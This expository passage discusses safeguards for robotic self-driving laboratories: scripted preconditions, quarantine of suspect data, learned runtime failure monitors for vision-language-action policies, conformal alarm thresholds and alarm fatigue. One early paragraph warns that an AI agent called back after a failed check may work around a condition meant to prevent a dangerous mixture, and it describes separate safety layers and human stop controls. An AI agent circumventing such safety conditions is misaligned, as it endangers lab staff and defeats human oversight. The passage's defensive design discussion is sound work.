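A check is easy to forget when a laboratory reuses a procedure months later. Bai and colleagues' self-building laboratory saves the conditions for a robot skill in the script itself. In one simulated test, the script required the gripper's opening to be 123 mm, give or take 1 mm, before the robot moved a plate. A tilted or missing plate would give a different width, and the transfer would not start. When the real robot lowered a plate into a holder, the script checked the height and contact force before opening the gripper.

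For pouring buffer, a laboratory might attach conditions like these:

| Condition | Source of the evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle is buffer from a tested supplier | Barcode and purchasing record | Put the bottle back and call a person |
| The gripper is holding a bottle of the expected width | Gripper position | Release it gently and try once more |
| The camera settings match those in the tests | Settings file | Don't start |
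| The bottle has lost 10 g, within 0.2 g | Scale under the shelf | Set the sample aside and stop |

The supplier condition would stop the robot when the white-capped buffer arrived, even though the bottle contains the right liquid. Stopping is sensible because nobody has yet tested the robot with that cap. But a script can check only the conditions that a person or the AI agent thought to include. If the list mentions the bottle's width but not its supplier, a new cap on the same bottle will pass.

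Calling the AI agent back when a condition fails is useful for a stuck plate, but risky if the condition was there to prevent a dangerous mixture, because the agent may find a way around it. The limits therefore have to apply to the agent too. Bai and colleagues send all physical commands through a separate layer of safety rules, and a person can stop the whole workflow from a separate control. They also took a digital fingerprint of the approved 236-command liquid-handling program and set the equipment to reject any altered version, though the robot could still run the approved program on the wrong bottles.

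The conditions may not hold elsewhere, so the project's website advises laboratories to check shared skills locally.

### Data collected before an alarm

When a check fails, the fault may have existed for some time. The laboratory should pause the software that chooses experiments. It should keep all results obtained since that check last passed, but leave them out of all analysis until someone has established which are sound. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that sample histories, calibrations and failures must remain traceable because one false observation can distort later decisions.

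In the reagent example, a technician might notice at Friday's stock check that the bottle of B is still full. If the last stock check was a week earlier, the quarantine covers that whole week, including the results for A. Records from the scales could then clear A's results by showing that A's bottle lost the right amount each time. The lab must discard the five results for B, or relabel them as results for water if the records prove that the robot used water.

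The laboratory also has to reverse the decisions that depended on the bad data. The 40 later experiments on A are accurate and can stay in the record, but the software chose them because it had wrongly ruled out B. The laboratory has to put B back on the list of candidates and have the software choose the next experiments again without the five false results.

Results should leave quarantine only on independent evidence, such as a barcode log, a weight or a repeat with a verified bottle. Plausibility is not enough to judge them by, because the five false yields looked excellent and a strange result from a sound run might be a discovery.

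Stored samples and raw measurements make this work much easier. The A-Lab's best-known paper shows why, although the dispute over it was about materials analysis, not robot vision. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the laboratory had made dozens of target compounds. Other researchers questioned whether the X-ray diffraction patterns, which are used to identify crystalline materials, showed those compounds, and whether the materials were new.

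The patterns still existed, so the team could re-analyse them by hand. Their *Author Correction* confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and classes the other four as inconclusive. It also removes a compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, and explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Re-analysis can correct a misread pattern, but it can't recover a measurement that the robot never made, such as the yield with reagent B.

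The more often a laboratory checks for mistakes, the fewer results it has to quarantine when it finds one. At 60 experiments a day, a weekly stock check can put 420 results in doubt, whereas weighing every pour limits the number to one.

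## Can a learned monitor notice the failure while the robot is running?

A runtime monitor follows the whole task and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, whereas a barcode scan or a weight measurement checks one fact at one moment. The monitor could therefore catch faults that nobody wrote a check for, such as a vial tipping over or an arm that has stopped making progress. But most such monitors are also neural networks, so a new kind of cap can cause errors in both the monitor and the robot.

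### Confidence, distance and learned failure scores

Most monitors reduce the current situation to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The cheapest score comes from the model's own confidence. If a classifier gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

1 − max(p₁, p₂, …)

With a threshold of 0.1, this is the rule that caught the two-bottle model's white label but missed the swapped colour.

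Some VLAs also produce probabilities, because they build each movement from a series of units called tokens and choose each token from a list. *SAFE* (2025) compares many failure scores for VLAs, including the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability of the chosen token. Its main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks held back for testing, four scores based on token probabilities each averaged between 54% and 62%.

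π0 doesn't use tokens. For models like it, a monitor can draw several possible movements for the same image and measure how much they differ. The best score of this kind averaged 71%, but drawing ten movements instead of one took π0 about one and a half times as long.

A distance score measures how unfamiliar the image is. Before a network gives its answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The monitor stores these lists for the training images and finds the k stored lists e₁ to e_k that are closest to the new one, e:

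distance = (‖e − e₁‖ + … + ‖e − e_k‖) / k

The two-bottle model shows that the result depends on where in the network the monitor takes its measurements. If it uses the two inputs, 3c and h, the training bottles are at (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The tall bottle with the white label is at (0, 1), 3 units from the nearest training bottle, and the squat bottle with the red label is at (3, −1), 2 units away. A threshold of 1.5 catches both. If the monitor uses the model's final score instead, the training bottles are at 5 and −5, the white-label bottle is at 0.5, and the squat red-label bottle is at 4, only 1 unit from the tall training bottle. The same threshold misses the squat bottle because the score retains little information about shape.

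The raw image would preserve that information, but moving a bottle by a few centimetres changes thousands of pixels, so an ordinary bottle in a new place could look stranger than a new cap. An unfamiliar object also doesn't always cause a failure, and if the robot handles white caps well, every alarm about them is false. The distance scores in *SAFE* therefore use both past successes and past failures, subtracting the distance to the failures from the distance to the successes. The best of these scores reached 74% on the held-back simulated tasks.

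The method that *SAFE* itself proposes trains a small network to predict failure from the VLA's internal representations. At each time step, the small network g turns the representation into a number, the logistic function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds up the results so far:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training pushes the score up towards t in failed runs and down towards 0 in successful ones. Someone has to label each run as a success or a failure, but doesn't have to mark when a failed run went wrong. The calculation adds less than a millisecond per step.

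The monitor can work on new tasks only if different failures produce similar representations inside the policy. When π0-FAST was run in a simulator, the representations from failing runs of different tasks gathered in the same region. In two other simulated examples, the robot missed its grasp but continued to the placing movement, and the monitor raised an alarm. The same kind of silent failure would leave a laboratory robot making a pouring movement with nothing in its gripper.

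On the held-back simulated tasks, the learned score reached 78%, four points better than the best distance score. The monitor did worse on new tasks with a real Franka arm. The researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and held back three tasks at a time. The monitor scored 87% on the tasks it had trained on and 64% on the held-back tasks, meaning that on a new task it ranked a failed run above a successful one only about two times in three.

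A monitor that reads the policy's internal state may also fail to notice that the robot is using the wrong bottle. If the policy has mistaken the acid for the buffer and is pouring it competently, its internal state could look the same as in a successful run.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold from past runs. The laboratory takes n successful runs that the monitor did not train on, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. If it will accept false alarms in a proportion α of successful runs, it sets the threshold at the score in position

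k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, that is the 95th score. The next successful run brings the total to 100. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th is at most 5%. The argument works for any score, however crude. At α = 0.05 it needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

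*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run, because failure scores normally rise as a task goes on. At time t, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin. *FailureSpot* (2026), which scores each moment of a run separately, also calibrates a changing threshold on successful runs.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. It also holds only if the next run resembles the calibration runs, which is not the case under a distribution shift. Suppose the highest scores in successful runs with blue caps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the 5% threshold is 9.5. If white caps add 2 to every score, every successful run that would have scored above 7.5 triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 25%. A change that lowered the scores would be worse, because the monitor would miss more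 failures even as its false-alarm rate improved.

*SAFE* calibrated its monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

One remedy is to include altered scenes in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added unrelated objects, new backgrounds and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a monitor like the one in *SAFE*, then tested it on a real arm with further changes, including new objects and lighting. The monitor was graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. Averaged over nine alarm settings, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0. Sounding the alarm on every run would have scored 0.77 and 0.73, because more than half of the test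 runs failed, so for π0 the monitor still did worse on this measure than a constant alarm. The nine settings include very strict ones that miss many failures, which lowers the monitor's average. Rajaprakash and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee for changes in general.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other gap by calibrating on failed runs as well. Its procedure looks for thresholds that keep false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another. "In time" means before a person would have stepped in, so someone has to mark that point in every failed run. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run of the experiment that had a certified threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held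 in 40 to 86% of those runs, compared with 0 to 21% for earlier methods. That is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least 14% of those runs, so it is hard to call it a guarantee.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first image and the instruction to estimate what kind of shift the robot faces, and gives that estimate to its failure predictor. For a laboratory with a new cap, the dependable method is still to recalibrate with that cap, which takes at least 19 successful runs at a 5% limit.

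### Cameras that check each step

A camera outside the policy can check the result of a step directly. The question is then much narrower, such as whether the vials are in the rack, so a small set of photographs may be enough to train the monitor.

The 2025 paper *Speak, Start, See, Sense* describes a system that checks racks of standard 20 mL glass vials and, when it finds an error, alerts the operator and gives a reason. Its developers took fewer than 50 photographs, covering one acceptable arrangement and three kinds of fault with missing or misplaced items. They expanded these to 205 by altering copies, but altered copies can't show what a different brand of vial looks like. The best detector, a standard model called YOLO v11, had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of its detections were correct. Precision doesn't measure how many faults the detector overlooks.

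Photographs of faults are often the hardest training data to obtain, because a reliable robot rarely makes mistakes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, needed photographs of air bubbles in pipette tips, which make the dose too small. They produced bubbles in only 46% of deliberate attempts. They therefore had an image generator edit photographs of real tips, changing the colour and level of the liquid and adding or removing bubbles. It produced 3,600 images in about half an hour for $68, and 3,022 passed their checks.

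They then trained the same network on different mixtures, always with 2,240 images in total, and tested it on 480 real photographs:

| Synthetic share of training images | Accuracy | Errors in 480 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 2 |
| Half | 99.4% | 3 |
| Three-quarters | 99.2% | 4 |
| All | 85.0% | 72 |

Synthetic images could replace most, but not all, of the real ones. The task was also about as easy as it could be, because the robot held every tip in the same place, against a matte-black background and in front of a fixed camera. The liquids came in five colours, including clear. Liu and colleagues split the photographs at random rather than by colour, so the 99.6% doesn't show how well the checker would do with a sixth colour.

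A camera check that uses a fixed rule instead of a learned model can still depend on colour. Munguia-Galeano, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-source Capping Machine Suitable for Confined Spaces*, describe a machine that screws caps onto vials and checks them with such a rule. The software measures light reflected from the glass threads in the blue part of the image, and classes the cap as missing or crooked if there is more than a set amount. A blue cap could presumably trigger a false alarm. All 100 caps in the main test went on correctly, so that test doesn't show whether the check can detect a failure. A cap can also look right and still leak. In a separate test, one vial of acetone capped by the machine lost 14% of its contents in three days.

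Other checkers correct the robot while it is moving. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) made simulated arms fail by shifting, twisting or freezing them partway through a task, and recorded movements that would have saved the attempt. They trained a vision-language model on about 131,000 of these examples. Every ten steps, the model takes over from the policy, checks whether the task is failing, and moves the arm if it is.

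The learned monitor told failures from successes in 90.9% of test cases, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o and 62.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no failure" every time and scored 24.0%, which means 76% of the cases were failures. Always answering "failure" would therefore have beaten both GPT-4o and Gemini.

Across three tasks with cubes, the checker raised average success by 4.0 percentage points for π0-FAST, 8.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 22.6 for OpenVLA, which had started at 14.7%. Lin and colleagues note that it corrects movements but can't yet correct errors about objects. For example, it might realign a gripper with a bottle, but it wouldn't correct a robot that was reaching for the wrong bottle.

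### LabRobFail

The most relevant test of a learned monitor for laboratories is *LabRobFail*, from July 2026. Its simulator creates failures in three ways. It adds random errors to the arm's position and angle or stops the gripper from responding to a command. It changes friction, mass or a liquid's viscosity, which can make a beaker slip, for example. It also alters the procedure by skipping a step, reversing two steps or using the wrong object.

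The resulting dataset has more than 20,000 runs of over 70 tasks, with successful and failed versions recorded under the same conditions. The failures fall into 11 types, including a slipped object, a missed grasp, an omitted step and a movement that stops early. No type is specifically for using the wrong bottle, although the simulator can swap reagents.

A monitor receives a grid of timestamped still images from several cameras and answers six questions. It must list the actions in the task and decide whether anything went wrong. If something did, it must identify what went wrong, when it happened, how serious it was and how to correct it.

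Seven general-purpose models judged whether anything had gone wrong and were right 47.0 to 59.5% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, scored 52.3%. None of the seven correctly identified the moment of the failure more than 16% of the time. Later models may do better.

The researchers then trained one of the seven, Qwen3-VL, on their own data. The table gives its accuracy before and after this training:

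| Test setting | Detecting a failure, before | Detecting a failure, after | Finding the moment, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scenes | 59.50% | 90.83% | 77.21% |
| New scenes | 68.27% | 85.56% | 74.39% |
| New objects | 64.86% | 79.15% | 60.22% |
| New objects and scenes | 62.83% | 71.02% | 41.41% |

The trained model's advantage over the untrained one shrank from 31 percentage points in familiar settings to 8 when both objects and scenes were new. New objects hurt the monitor more than new scenes did, much as new target colours hurt robot policies more than new tablecloths do. The monitor was therefore weakest where a robot is most likely to need it. The comparison doesn't isolate colour, so a white cap alone could have a smaller effect.

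All of this was in simulation, and the monitor trained entirely on simulated images. The bubble checker scored about 15 points lower when trained only on synthetic images, which suggests that *LabRobFail*'s scores might also drop on a real bench.

The researchers also used the monitor to supervise two policies, OpenVLA and ACT. When it detected a failure, it wrote a correction in words, and a fixed dictionary converted the words into movements. Each figure with the monitor comes from 25 trials:

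| Policy and task | Success alone | Success with the monitor | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, picking | 76% | 84% | 8 |
| OpenVLA, placing | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| OpenVLA, pouring | 16% | 28% | 12 |
| OpenVLA, opening a drying oven | 28% | 40% | 12 |
| OpenVLA, closing a drying oven | 12% | 20% | 8 |
| ACT, picking | 64% | 68% | 4 |
| ACT, placing | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| ACT, pouring | 32% | 48% | 16 |

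With 25 trials per task, each success adds 4 percentage points, so these gains are only one to four extra successes each, too few for any single row to be convincing. If the policies alone also had 25 trials per task, they succeeded in 82 of 200 trials without the monitor and 100 of 200 with it, a gain of 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. All eight changes are in the same direction, which would happen by chance in only about one in 128 such experiments, so the monitor probably did help. The robots were still unreliable, with more than half of the supervised pours failing.

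### How many alarms are real?

An accuracy of 90.83% seems high, but most steps in a working laboratory succeed, and every success is an opportunity for a false alarm. Let p be the proportion of steps that fail, where a step is a whole operation such as picking up a beaker. If the monitor is right with probability a about failures and successes alike, the proportion of alarms that are real is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a))

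Suppose that 2% of steps fail. In familiar settings this gives

0.02 × 0.9083 / (0.02 × 0.9083 + 0.98 × 0.0917) ≈ 0.17

With new objects and scenes, a falls to 0.7102 and the result is about 0.05. In 1,000 steps, 20 of which fail, the monitor would do roughly this:

| Setting | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 18 | 2 | 90 | 17% |
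| New objects | 16 | 4 | 204 | 7% |
| New objects and scenes | 14 | 6 | 284 | 5% |

The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that the monitor is equally accurate on failures and successes. *LabRobFail* gives one accuracy figure for both. If half of its familiar test cases were failures, the same 90.83% could come from a monitor that recognises 99% of successes and about 83% of failures. In that case, 63% of its alarms would be real. Podolinsky and colleagues say users need to know the proportion of alarms that are real as well as the monitor's error rates. A laboratory should ask for that proportion, or for separate error rates on failures and successes, before buying a monitor.

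A narrow check does much better. The bubble checker trained on real images raised one false alarm in 225 photographs of bubble-free tips and missed one bubble in 255. If 2% of tips had bubbles, about 82% of its alarms would be real. But one false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The 95% upper limit is about 2%, and at that rate only half of the alarms would be real.

### Alarm fatigue and delay

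Suppose a robot performs 500 steps overnight, and a technician needs five minutes to check each alarm. At the rates in the table, the monitor would raise about 54 alarms in familiar settings, and the technician would spend four and a half hours checking them to find nine failures. With new objects and scenes, it would raise about 149 alarms, which would take more than twelve hours to check. People who have dismissed five false alarms in a row are likely to check the sixth less carefully or switch the monitor off, which could leave real failures unnoticed.

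Even a monitor that ranks situations very well can interrupt the robot too often. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple monitor on OpenVLA's internal state. In failed runs, the monitor scored a step just before the failure higher than an earlier step 97% of the time. A score based on how much the robot's movements changed when the image shook slightly did no better than guessing.

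With its threshold set on ordinary runs, the same monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run when nothing covered the image, although warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the robot also fails many ordinary runs. But a run has many steps, so even a low false-alarm rate per step can affect most runs. If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checks, 63% of faultless runs would include at least one. Conformal calibration should therefore use the highest score in each run, not the scores of single steps.

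Mahato and Ren also tested a colour shift across the whole image. It caused no failures in 100 runs, so they couldn't measure whether the monitor would detect one. When they shifted the image sideways instead, the 97% dropped to 69%.

Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more failures. The best setting depends on what a missed failure costs. Looking into an alarm is worthwhile, on average, if

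proportion of alarms that are real × cost of a missed failure > cost of looking

If 17% of alarms are real, a five-minute check by a person saves time on average when a missed failure would waste more than half an hour. If only 5% are real, the failure would have to waste about an hour and three-quarters. A laboratory might accept either rate when the robot is handling its only tissue sample, but neither when it is rinsing a beaker. The laboratory can also reduce the number of checks people make by having each alarm trigger an automatic check first, such as weighing the bottle, and calling a person only if that check also finds a problem.

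The alarm must also come early enough. If a robot pours the wrong liquid at 5 mL per second and the monitor takes two seconds to decide, 10 mL will already be in the beaker. Monitors that read the policy's internal state are fast enough to avoid this, but large vision-language models are slower. Lin and colleagues' checker added between 3.8 and 9.1 seconds to runs that had taken 29 to 112 seconds, although most of the added time came from the simulator planning new movements.

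It isn't always clear when a failure begins, because a robot that misses a bottle twice may succeed on the third try. For *SAFE*, annotators therefore marked the moment when they would have taken over, or the end of the run if the robot had merely run out of time. With π0-FAST in the simulator, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. It was presumably detecting scenes that are difficult for the policy. A laboratory could use such a warning to stop the robot before it opens anything.

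Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because they suspected that with later images it would learn to recognize tasks that had already failed instead of tasks about to fail. This improved early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned monitor. Their monitor also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which could help the robot decide whether to retry or stop.

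Delay matters least when the robot can pause without harm. The bubble checker takes up to three seconds, but it runs after the robot has drawn up the liquid and before it dispenses any. It can therefore catch a bubble while the sample in the well is still untouched, and after a false alarm the robot only has to refill the tip.
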